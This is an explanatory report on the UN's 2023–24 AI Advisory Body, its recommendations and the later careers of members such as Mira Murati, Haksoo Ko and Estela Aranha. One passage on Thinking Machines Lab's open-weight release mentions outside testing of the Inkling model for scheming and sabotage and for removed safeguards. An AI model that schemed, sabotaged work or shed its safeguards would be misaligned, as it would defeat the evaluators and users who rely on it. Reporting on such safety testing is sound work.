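# The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI and what they did next

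## What was the UN's advisory body on AI, and who sat on it?

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a temporary group of 39 people whom António Guterres appointed on 26 October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. Its members were to study the problem, consult widely and recommend what the UN and its member states should do, but they had no regulatory power. They published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, and their twelve-month mandate ended soon after.

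### Why Guterres set it up, and how he chose the members

Guterres had first proposed such a body in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for the UN's work on digital technology. By the time he appointed it, governments were regularly signing AI principles and declarations, but they were mostly the same governments. The final report counted which countries had joined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 summit. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group. The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so it exaggerates those countries' exclusion from AI discussions as a whole,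 but it shows fairly well which countries were missing from the smaller ones.

Member states put candidates forward, and the UN also held a public call. Guterres chose from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. The terms of reference called for 38 members, balanced by gender, age, region and expertise, plus a "member Secretary". Amandeep Singh Gill, then the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, evidently held that extra seat, since he was the only UN official on the list and his office housed the small secretariat. Donors paid for the body's work.

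The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University and Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, served as co-rapporteurs.

All the members served in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves and not for an employer or a government. Manyika's name in the final report therefore did not commit Google to it. The members described the text as a "majority consensus" and did not expect anyone to endorse every point, so readers cannot infer from it what any one member thought of a particular proposal. Members could keep their jobs and the interests that came with them. Natasha Crampton advised on rules for AI companies while she was Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and Omar Sultan Al Olama did so while he was the AI minister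 of the United Arab Emirates.

### The 39 members by post

The count below follows the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the list that came out on the day of the appointment.

| Post when appointed | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 15 | Anna Abramova (MGIMO, Moscow), Paolo Benanti (Pontifical Gregorian University), Virginia Dignum (Umeå), Arisa Ema (Tokyo), Wendy Hall (Southampton), Andreas Krause (ETH Zurich), Maria Vanina Martinez Posse (IIIA-CSIC, Barcelona), Petri Myllymäki (Helsinki), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye (Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University), Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study), Craig Ramlal (West Indies), Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem (Pretoria), Marietje Schaake (Stanford), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Zhang Linghan (China University of Political Science and Law) |
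| Government, parliament, court or regulator | 9 | Latifa Al-Abdulkarim (Saudi Arabia), Omar Sultan Al Olama (United Arab Emirates), Estela Aranha (Brazil), Carme Artigas (Spain), Anna Christmann (Germany), He Ruimin (Singapore), Haksoo Ko (South Korea), Philip Thigo (Kenya), Jimena Viveros (Mexico) |
| Company | 6 | Ian Bremmer (Eurasia Group), Natasha Crampton (Microsoft), Hiroaki Kitano (Sony), James Manyika (Google), Mira Murati (OpenAI), Nazneen Rajani (Hugging Face) |
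| Civil society | 5 | Abeba Birhane (Mozilla Foundation), Nighat Dad (Digital Rights Foundation), Vilas Dhar (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation), Mohamed Farahat (North Africa Internet Governance Forum), Sharad Sharma (iSPIRT Foundation) |
| International organisation | 1 | Amandeep Singh Gill (UN) |
| Doubtful | 3 | Ran Balicer, Rahaf Harfoush, Jaan Tallinn |

Three members are hard to classify. Balicer was deputy director general of Clalit, Israel's largest healthcare organisation, which is neither a ministry nor an ordinary company. Harfoush is listed only as a "Digital Anthropologist". Tallinn is listed as a co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, but he is also a technology investor. Universities remain the largest group wherever these three are placed, and companies can at most equal governments in number. Some other placings are also judgement calls. Al-Abdulkarim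 sat in the Saudi parliament and taught computer science, and is counted here under the post the UN listed first. Dhar's grant-making foundation counts as civil society.

The members came from 33 countries, but their employers were less widely spread. The UN lists Manyika under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania and Crampton under New Zealand, though all three worked for American companies.

### From appointment to final report

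The interim report came out less than two months after the members were appointed. It set out principles and functions for international governance but did not yet propose particular institutions. The members then spent the first half of 2024 consulting. They held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts, on subjects from agriculture to military uses of AI, and received over 250 written submissions. They met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. The final report came out on 19 September 2024, the date of the press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

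In May 2024 Gill's office asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were about 14 kinds of harm from AI over the next 18 months. Western respondents were most worried about damage to the integrity of information, and the others about states' use of AI in armed conflict. Both groups were least worried about AI systems taking unintended autonomous actions and about AI systems interacting with one another in unintended ways. The invitations went out through the UN's and the members' own networks, so the respondents were not a random sample of experts, but the members had the survey results in front of them as they wrote.

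### The seven recommendations and what became of them

In the same month as the final report, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that committed them to two of the Advisory Body's ideas. It is hard to say how much credit the Advisory Body deserves, because diplomats were already negotiating the Compact while the members were still at work. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, write that the final report "helped catalyze" the new institutions. That seems fair, although their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had urged the Advisory Body to support an international panel and so has an interest in that account.

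The first recommendation was for an independent scientific panel that would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with shorter digests every quarter. This is the proposal the UN has followed most closely. The United Nations records that the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). The panel presented a preliminary report on 6 July 2026, warning that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

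Second, the members wanted governments and others to meet twice a year to compare policies, discuss the panel's findings and share information about serious AI incidents. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the Scientific Panel. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, so the meetings are roughly yearly. De Mooij's essay for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), identifies the main difficulty, which is that including every country gives a forum legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything of substance.

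The third proposal was an AI standards exchange. Three large groups of standards bodies had issued 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, without agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards and identify gaps. Its progress is harder to trace than that of the Scientific Panel. In his speech opening the Global Dialogue (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), Guterres called for common baselines and common methods of evaluating advanced systems but did not mention a standards exchange. The speech is weak evidence of whether the exchange has progressed, because technical work of this kind can go on for years without being mentioned in an opening speech.

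The fourth recommendation was a network of training centres that would give officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs access to expertise, computing power and data. By July 2026 more than 20 states had nominated centres to what the UN now calls the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Nominating a centre is an early step and gives little indication of how much computing power anyone will receive.

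The fifth proposal was a global fund for AI, meant to pay for such access in countries that could not otherwise afford it. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres for voluntary ways of financing this, and he submitted a report on the options in 2025. That September, at the launch of the Global Dialogue, he promised consultations with states and possible funders, according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he called for a fund of $3 billion, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The fund was still a proposal in July. Hickok and colleagues list it among the initiatives that he "announced" in Geneva that month, but he said there that he would shortly send the General Assembly his recommendations for a fund.

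The sixth recommendation was a global framework for AI training data. It would set common definitions and standards for recording where the data comes from, and support data trusts and regulated marketplaces so that places with little data could take part. The members suggested that the UN's commission on trade law might begin the process. Guterres did not mention this framework in Geneva either, and the same caution applies.

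Finally, the members asked for a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to coordinate their other six proposals. The UN has given much of this work to its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which Gill leads and which covers more than AI. In September 2026, ODET launched a tool to help governments write national AI strategies, with Lesotho as the first user, according to the programme for its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. The Advisory Body had argued that one office could serve the panel and the dialogue more cheaply than several, but ODET shares the Global Dialogue's secretariat with Guterres's own office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

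### Why the members did not propose an agency

The terms of reference had invited the Advisory Body to work out the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. The final report discusses the idea at some length but does not recommend it, partly because the members thought a large international institution would be difficult to build and preferred a network of light ones. They also thought the usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, fits AI badly. That agency deals with specific materials and processes, many of them under state control, and with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide. AI's strongest capabilities are spread across companies as well as states, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor difficult to hide.

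At a business conference in New York in November 2024, Artigas gave her own reasons for not wanting an international AI agency. She argued that plenty of groups, treaties and guidelines already apply to AI, and that a new agency would mean a huge reorganisation (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency*). Her examples were the Geneva Convention for AI in defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property.

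Those examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither the Geneva Convention nor the intellectual property organisation provides for testing powerful new models before release. The final report itself says that many UN bodies deal with AI but none covers it comprehensively. Artigas has a good argument against an agency for everything to do with AI, since it would often conflict with existing mandates, but that argument is much weaker against a narrow agency that monitors the most dangerous systems.

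In the final report, the members also made the case for that kind of agency. They wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The possible triggers they named were the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They warned that a response might come too late if it waited for the threat to appear, so they proposed keeping watch through the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. But watching helps only if states can then act quickly, and the precedent the members cited is not encouraging. Limits on chemical weapons took from 1899 to 1993 to grow into the Chemical Weapons Convention.

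In September 2026 Guterres went further than the Advisory Body had, proposing to the General Assembly a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Donald Trump replied from the same podium that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports both speeches. Guterres repeated the call in Barbados on 23 November and urged states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework is not an agency, but someone would have to carry out the oversight. Guterres will not be the one to work out who, because he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes.

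### Later posts and continued posts

In this report, a later post is a position that a member took up after being appointed on 26 October 2023, and a continued post is one that a member already held on that date and kept afterwards. Nazneen Rajani was a lead researcher at the AI company Hugging Face when she was appointed, and the United Nations' updated *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists her later post as founder and chief executive of Collinear AI. Vilas Dhar has a continued post, as he was president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation in October 2023 and still held that title at ODET's event in September 2026.

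A member's impressive title can easily be mistaken for a result of serving on the Advisory Body. Haksoo Ko chaired South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, throughout his time on the Body, but he had joined the regulator in 2022, a year before his UN role began, so that role can't explain how he got there.

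## What did the members from companies, investment and philanthropy do next?

Ten members came from business or from organisations close to it, counting the foundation president Vilas Dhar, the Indian think-tank founder Sharad Sharma and the health executive Ran Balicer. Two, Mira Murati and Nazneen Rajani, are known to have changed their main job. Each left an AI company to start their own, and Murati's is now one of the better-funded AI startups in the world.

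### Mira Murati leaves OpenAI

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when Guterres appointed her on 26 October 2023. Three weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and put her in charge. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear three days later, and she went back to her old job after Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had written a 52-page memo about his concerns with Altman, relying heavily on screenshots and information from Murati.

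The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. On 25 September, about a month before the body's mandate ended, Murati announced that she was leaving OpenAI to do her "own exploration". There is no sign that her departure was connected to the report. Two of OpenAI's senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced their departures soon after hers.

In February 2025 she launched Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco as its chief executive, with about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and other competitors. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, became chief scientist. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means it is for-profit but its directors have to balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose is to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable, and generally capable".

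### Money raised and money discussed

The lab has two completed investments on record. The first, in mid-2025, was close to $2 billion and was led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). The $10 billion is the company's value before the investment. Other reports give $12 billion, which includes the new money. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, put in $10 million and had to amend its 2025 budget to do so.

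The chip maker Nvidia made the second investment. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced it on 10 March, calling it "significant" without giving the amount. The two companies also agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing systems, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so this is a commitment to train models on a very large scale.

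Any larger raise is still only under discussion. In late 2025 the lab was looking for up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* later described negotiations over $1 billion or more, at a valuation of $40 billion or above before the new money, and said that Accel, an existing investor, might lead the round. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reported that by 6 September 2026 the amount under discussion had grown to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. Two months later the company was still preparing the round, according to the Russian business journalist Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

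Investors have discussed a price of $40 billion, but nobody is known to have paid it. Nvidia's part in the talks also makes the figure harder to interpret, because Nvidia sells the lab its computing systems and would presumably get some of its investment back as payment. A valuation that rests on a supplier's money is weaker evidence of what independent investors think the company is worth.

### The co-founders who left

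During these talks, co-founders were leaving the lab. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. According to *Thinking Machines Lab*, a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, the lab lost a senior researcher and three of its six original co-founders, including the chief technology officer, in four months.

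Contrary Research also describes a dispute before the January departures. Three members of the team told Murati that they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that she give Zoph the final say over technical decisions. She answered that she was unhappy with Zoph's recent productivity. The three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving there together, so the dispute may have been as much a symptom of their leaving as a cause. The departures were not limited to the founders, and by November 2026 a third of the team had gone, some of them to Meta, according to Стаценко.

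### Tinker, interaction models and Inkling

The lab released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning AI models, which means training an existing model further so that it does a particular job better. Users design the training and submit it over the internet, and the lab runs it on its own machines. Tinker works with open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. Early users included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*.

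In 2026 the lab previewed what it calls interaction models, a system for collaborating with people live. On 15 July it released Inkling, the first general model that the lab itself had trained. Inkling takes in text, images and audio but produces only text (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). The company wrote in its announcement, *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Inkling's selling point is that customers can change it. To demonstrate this, the staff asked Inkling to turn itself into a model that never uses the letter "e". Inkling generated the training data and the test, ran the fine-tuning job on Tinker and loaded the resulting weights.

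Inkling was the leading open-weight model from outside China when it came out, but it drew on two Chinese models. The lab based the architecture on DeepSeek-V3 and used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the data for the later stages of training, though it trained the weights from scratch. Murati's team could use those models because their makers had published the weights, which helps explain why the lab cares about openness.

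Two smaller models followed. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at any moment, so they cost less to run than their total size suggests.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | Open from the start |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion | Open from the start |
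| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion | 17 billion | Closed at first, with release planned for the following week |

Inkling-Small roughly matches the original Inkling at about a quarter of its size, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on the day of the model's launch, reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on an independent index of model performance, 18 points above Inkling-Small, and would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released.

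Some of the improvement is less impressive than it looks. On a test of factual knowledge, the new model's hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27%, mainly because it attempted 53% of the questions, compared with 77% for its predecessor. It is useful for a model to decline questions it would get wrong, but accuracy rose only from 32% to 34%. The new model also uses about four times as many output tokens (units of text) per task. Later in November the lab added Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

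### Releasing weights in stages

Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) on 31 July, two weeks after Inkling's weights went public. The paper sets out how the lab means to handle such releases. Handling them is difficult because once people have copies of a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards.

Before it opens a model, the lab wants to know which harmful tasks the model can do and what happens if somebody removes its guardrails. It also wants to know how ready the world is for the model, particularly whether organisations can patch their software early or catch attacks in progress. These aims conflict in practice, because defenders learn by working with capable models, and widening access for them may also let in attackers.

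The lab proposes to widen access in steps. It can offer a model through a monitored interface, so that users never hold the weights. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on the lab's machines, or give access to vetted defenders. At each step it would pick the most open option that the evidence supports. A model too risky to open now might become safe to open later, as defences improve.

For Inkling, the lab mainly assessed whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its staff tested whether the model knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and whether it could use that knowledge. They also fine-tuned it to bring out its worst-case capabilities. Four outside organisations had early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in weapons and cyberattacks, Apollo Research for scheming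 and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. The lab concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

This standard is sensible for a model that is behind the best ones, but every strong open release raises the baseline for judging the next. Several labs could each pass the test in turn while the total risk keeps rising. Thinking Machines Lab partly concedes this when it calls a finding of no advance in dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

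Inkling 2 Small was the first of these models to go through the stages. Thinking Machines Lab said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it would offer the model through Tinker with closed weights, and that it intended to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. Half the reason for the stages was to give defenders time to learn from the model and fix what they find. A week is much too short for that, though it may be enough to finish the safety tests.

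### Murati on structural checks

The lab also decides for itself when the evidence is good enough. This is awkward because Murati had argued a few weeks earlier that the AI industry has too few structural checks. A structural check is ordinarily a limit built into an institution that works whether or not the person in charge is trustworthy. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that she made this argument in June 2026, in her first major public appearance in 18 months, where she also reflected on Altman's firing.

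In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. Whether or not the board was right to fire him, his return suggests that it had less power over him in practice than it had formally.

Murati complained in June that the industry has too little to restrain people in her position, and her own company does not obviously do better. She reportedly holds a board vote weighted to give her a majority, and the founders' shares carry 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. This arrangement could let her refuse investors who want a risky model released early, but it also makes safety depend on her judgement.

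### The other nine members

Nazneen Rajani left Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models, to found Collinear AI, a move similar to Murati's but on a smaller scale.

James Manyika is still a senior vice president at Google, where he has overseen Google Research and Google Labs since April 2023. His term on the US State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board ended in December 2024, and his term as vice-chair of the committee that advises the American president on AI ended in April 2025. In 2026 he became a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission, where he again advises on AI while working for a company that sells it. The commission is a UN initiative that brings together heads of state, company executives and heads of UN agencies.

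Vilas Dhar also has a continued post, at the head of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds uses of AI for public purposes.

Jaan Tallinn, who made his money as a founding engineer of Skype, has funded both AI companies and research into the dangers of AI. He led an early funding round for Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that called on AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. A pause would have slowed down the kind of companies he had invested in.

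The other five, Natasha Crampton, Hiroaki Kitano, Ian Bremmer, Sharad Sharma and Ran Balicer, all held senior posts when they joined. Sharma's organisation, iSPIRT, is a think tank that promotes India's public digital systems. For these five and Tallinn, the evidence with a date is the UN's list of October 2023, which shows the positions they held then but not whether they have moved since.

### The objection to industry members

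The case against having such people on the Advisory Body is that staff of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and an investor in Anthropic, helped write advice for governments on how to govern the AI industry. Even honest people tend to find their employer's view of a problem reasonable, and this can affect what they write even when they aren't lobbying.

Members served in a personal capacity under the UN's terms of appointment. Only six of the 39 worked for companies, or seven counting Tallinn, so they also could not have outvoted the rest.

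The headcount is less reassuring because people from companies held half of the four leading positions. Manyika was one of the two co-chairs and Bremmer one of the two co-rapporteurs. Serving in a personal capacity frees members from their employers' instructions, but they keep their salaries and shares. And because the members published a "majority consensus" without saying who had argued for what, outsiders can't check whether the industry members pushed the text in any direction. Murati was talking about AI companies when she asked for structural checks, but her argument applies here too, because a member's promise to speak for themselves is a check that depends on that member.

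The objection about industry influence is stronger as a criticism of the procedure than as an explanation of what the final report recommends. The best evidence for such influence would be the decision not to propose an international agency, which suited the companies. But Carme Artigas, who joined from the Spanish government, defended that decision in public, and the members did set out the conditions under which states might need an institution with enforcement powers. One would not expect that if companies had controlled the text. Critics have since raised conflicts of interest over the Scientific Panel too.

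In the table, "as appointed" with the date October 2023 means that the job title comes from the UN's original list and may not be current.

| Member | Post when appointed | Latest post found | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Co-founder and chief executive, Thinking Machines Lab | March 2026 |
| Nazneen Rajani | Lead researcher, Hugging Face | Founder and chief executive, Collinear AI | Undated (UN's updated list) |
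| James Manyika | Senior vice president, Google | As appointed; also founding member, AI for Good Global Commission | 2026 |
| Vilas Dhar | President, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | As appointed | September 2026 |
| Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft | As appointed | October 2023 |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief technology officer, Sony | As appointed | October 2023 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; investor | As appointed | October 2023 |
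| Ian Bremmer | President and founder, Eurasia Group | As appointed | October 2023 |
| Sharad Sharma | Co-founder, iSPIRT Foundation | As appointed | October 2023 |
| Ran Balicer | Deputy director general, Clalit | As appointed | October 2023 |

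## Which members held public office or regulatory posts afterwards?

Of the eleven members covered here, only Estela Aranha seems to have gained binding authority in a later post. She became a judge on Brazil's highest electoral court, whose decisions parties, candidates and internet companies must obey. Haksoo Ko could penalise companies for misusing personal data, including in AI systems, but he already had that power when Guterres appointed him, and he gave it up in October 2025. Paolo Benanti, Marietje Schaake and Philip Thigo took on advisory or diplomatic roles, and Carme Artigas left government.

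### Haksoo Ko at Korea's privacy regulator

Ko took leave from his law professorship at Seoul National University to chair the PIPC in October 2022, according to *Haksoo Ko*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The chair ranks as a minister. Ko stepped down on 2 October 2025, the day the presidential office announced his successor, Song Kyunghee, according to Asia Business Daily's *Song Kyunghee, First Female Director-General at the Ministry of Science and ICT*. He had served the chair's full three-year term, so his departure needs no political explanation, although Song had worked on AI policy for the new president, Lee Jae-myung, before he appointed her.

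He is now back at the university and a senior fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, according to FPF's *Haksoo Ko*. In these roles he can advise governments and companies, but he no longer has the power to give them orders.

The PIPC enforces Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. The law applies to AI when a company trains a model on personal data or feeds such data into one, but it gives the PIPC no authority over models that are dangerous for other reasons. The PIPC can investigate companies, penalize them financially, order them to correct violations and make them publish the sanction. Its nine commissioners make decisions together, so the two cases below were decided under Ko but not by him alone.

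### A penalty for Kakao Pay and a lighter touch for DeepSeek

On 22 January 2025 the PIPC sanctioned Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, along with Apple and the Chinese payment company Alipay. Alipay had built a model that scored how likely each customer was to have enough money for their App Store purchases. Kakao Pay supplied the data without proper consent. PIPC (2025) found that Kakao Pay sent customers' information to Alipay three times in 2018 to help build the model, then sent data on about 40 million people every day from June 2019 to May 2024. The data included phone numbers, email addresses and account balances. Much of it came from Android users, although the scores were for Apple's store.

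The PIPC imposed a penalty of 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) on Kakao Pay. Apple had to pay 2.4 billion won (about $1.7 million), plus a much smaller fine, because it had not told users that Alipay was processing their data. Alipay was not fined, but the PIPC ordered it to destroy the scoring model.

Kakao Pay's penalty is about 150 won per person, or ten US cents, which is unlikely to worry a large company much. The order to Alipay is more interesting because destroying a model built on unlawfully obtained data takes away what the company gained. If the company may keep the model, a fine is just a price for the data. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* treats the case as an example of AI model deletion. The PIPC does not call the scoring model AI in its announcement, and it may have been a fairly simple statistical model. But the PIPC's reasoning was about where the data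 came from, so it seems to apply equally to a large neural network, where a company would lose far more by deleting it.

Kakao Pay sued to have the sanctions revoked and lost on 11 June 2026, eight months after Ko had left. Customers had agreed to the use of their data for identification, authentication and billing, but the Seoul Administrative Court did not accept that this covered sending it to Alipay for credit-style scores (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*).

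The PIPC was gentler with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot had become one of the world's most popular apps in early 2025. On 24 April 2025 the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February without the users' consent, according to RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data included users' prompts, which went to the Chinese company Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, as The Express Tribune reported. DeepSeek told the PIPC that this was meant to improve the service and that it had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April.

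The PIPC told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already transferred and to find a legal basis for sending data abroad. There is no report of a fine. Accounts differ on how binding the instruction was. IAPP calls it a corrective order, while The Express Tribune calls it a corrective recommendation. Both may be partly right, since Korean law treats a company that accepts such a recommendation as having received an order.

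DeepSeek accepted only some of the recommendations when it reopened downloads in Korea after about two months, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. It did let users opt out of having their inputs used for AI training. Going two months without new Korean users may have influenced the company as much as the legal status of the PIPC's request.

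### How Estela Aranha became an electoral judge

When Guterres appointed her, Aranha was a special adviser to Brazil's minister of justice. She worked on digital rights and the regulation of online platforms and AI, and in 2022 she had served on a commission of jurists that advised the Senate on an AI law, according to IAPP's *Estela Aranha*.

She now sits on the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which has seven judges. Three come from the Supreme Court and two from the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional cases. The country's president appoints the other two from a list of six lawyers that the Supreme Court draws up, according to TSE's *Structure*. Judges serve two-year terms, no more than two in a row, and this rotation is meant to keep the court out of party politics.

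Aranha holds one of the two lawyers' seats on the court. Her first term runs from 1 August 2025 to 1 August 2027, according to TSE's *Justices*, so she joined after serving on the UN body and in time for the general election of October 2026.

### The court's rules on AI in the 2026 election

The TSE also writes the detailed rules for each election, so its judges partly make the rules that they then apply. In March 2026 it approved TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amends the court's 2019 rules on election advertising. The amended rules include the following:

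- Campaigns have to label AI-made or AI-altered images, sound and video clearly, and name the technology they used.
- From 72 hours before the vote ends until 24 hours after, nobody may publish new AI-made content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
- Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank or recommend candidates or express a preference among them, even if a user asks.
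- AI companies may not create or alter images of candidates that contain nudity or sex.
- If a complainant would find it too hard to prove digital manipulation, a judge may shift the burden of proof. The person responsible for the content then has to show how they used AI and that the information is true.

The judges unanimously approved the ban around polling day, as Richter reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (2026). Aranha was on the court by then and presumably voted for it.

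The rule on AI systems is probably the hardest to enforce, because a chatbot's advice on how to vote goes to one person, who asked for it and has little reason to report it. A misleading video is public, so the rival party will find it and complain.

An older rule, already in force for the 2024 local elections, bans deepfakes outright. It forbids using AI to create or alter a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate, even with that person's permission. Labelling a deepfake does not make it legal, so the court has to decide which AI videos are deepfakes and which only need a label.

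### What the court decided

The TSE first took a strict view. In a case from the 2024 elections, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza had posted a video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. The court upheld a fine of 15,000 reais in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026). It held that faking the content for electoral purposes was enough to justify the fine, whether or not the video could mislead anyone.

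In August 2026 the court dealt with an AI video of a football match. Lindbergh Farias, a member of Congress and an ally of President Lula, had posted it unlabelled in June. It showed Lula's team beating a side that included Flávio Bolsonaro, the Liberal Party's presidential candidate, and the caption linked the Bolsonaro family to criminal militias. The Liberal Party asked the court to have the video removed.

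On 14 August, the TSE's judges unanimously confirmed an interim order that gave Farias 24 hours to take the video down (*Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000*, 2026). The order is fairly narrow because it deals only with the missing label. Farias could not repost the video without one, but he remained free to criticise Flávio Bolsonaro, including with satire and football metaphors. The court also refused, for the time being, the party's request to block copies automatically across platforms, because that could catch legitimate comment and news reports.

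Aranha was one of the seven judges, but André Mendonça wrote the decision, which went against an ally of Lula. The president fills Aranha's seat, and Lula was president when she was appointed. Her vote is only weak evidence that she does not simply side with the camp that chose her, because her six colleagues voted the same way.

Two and a half weeks later, the court voted four to three not to fine the Liberal Party, according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). The party had shown an AI video of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, Flávio's father, at its convention. The majority held that a deepfake has to be realistic and plausible, as Coura reported in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (2026). It also held that the video was not election advertising, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha,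 mas não vê ilícito* (2026).

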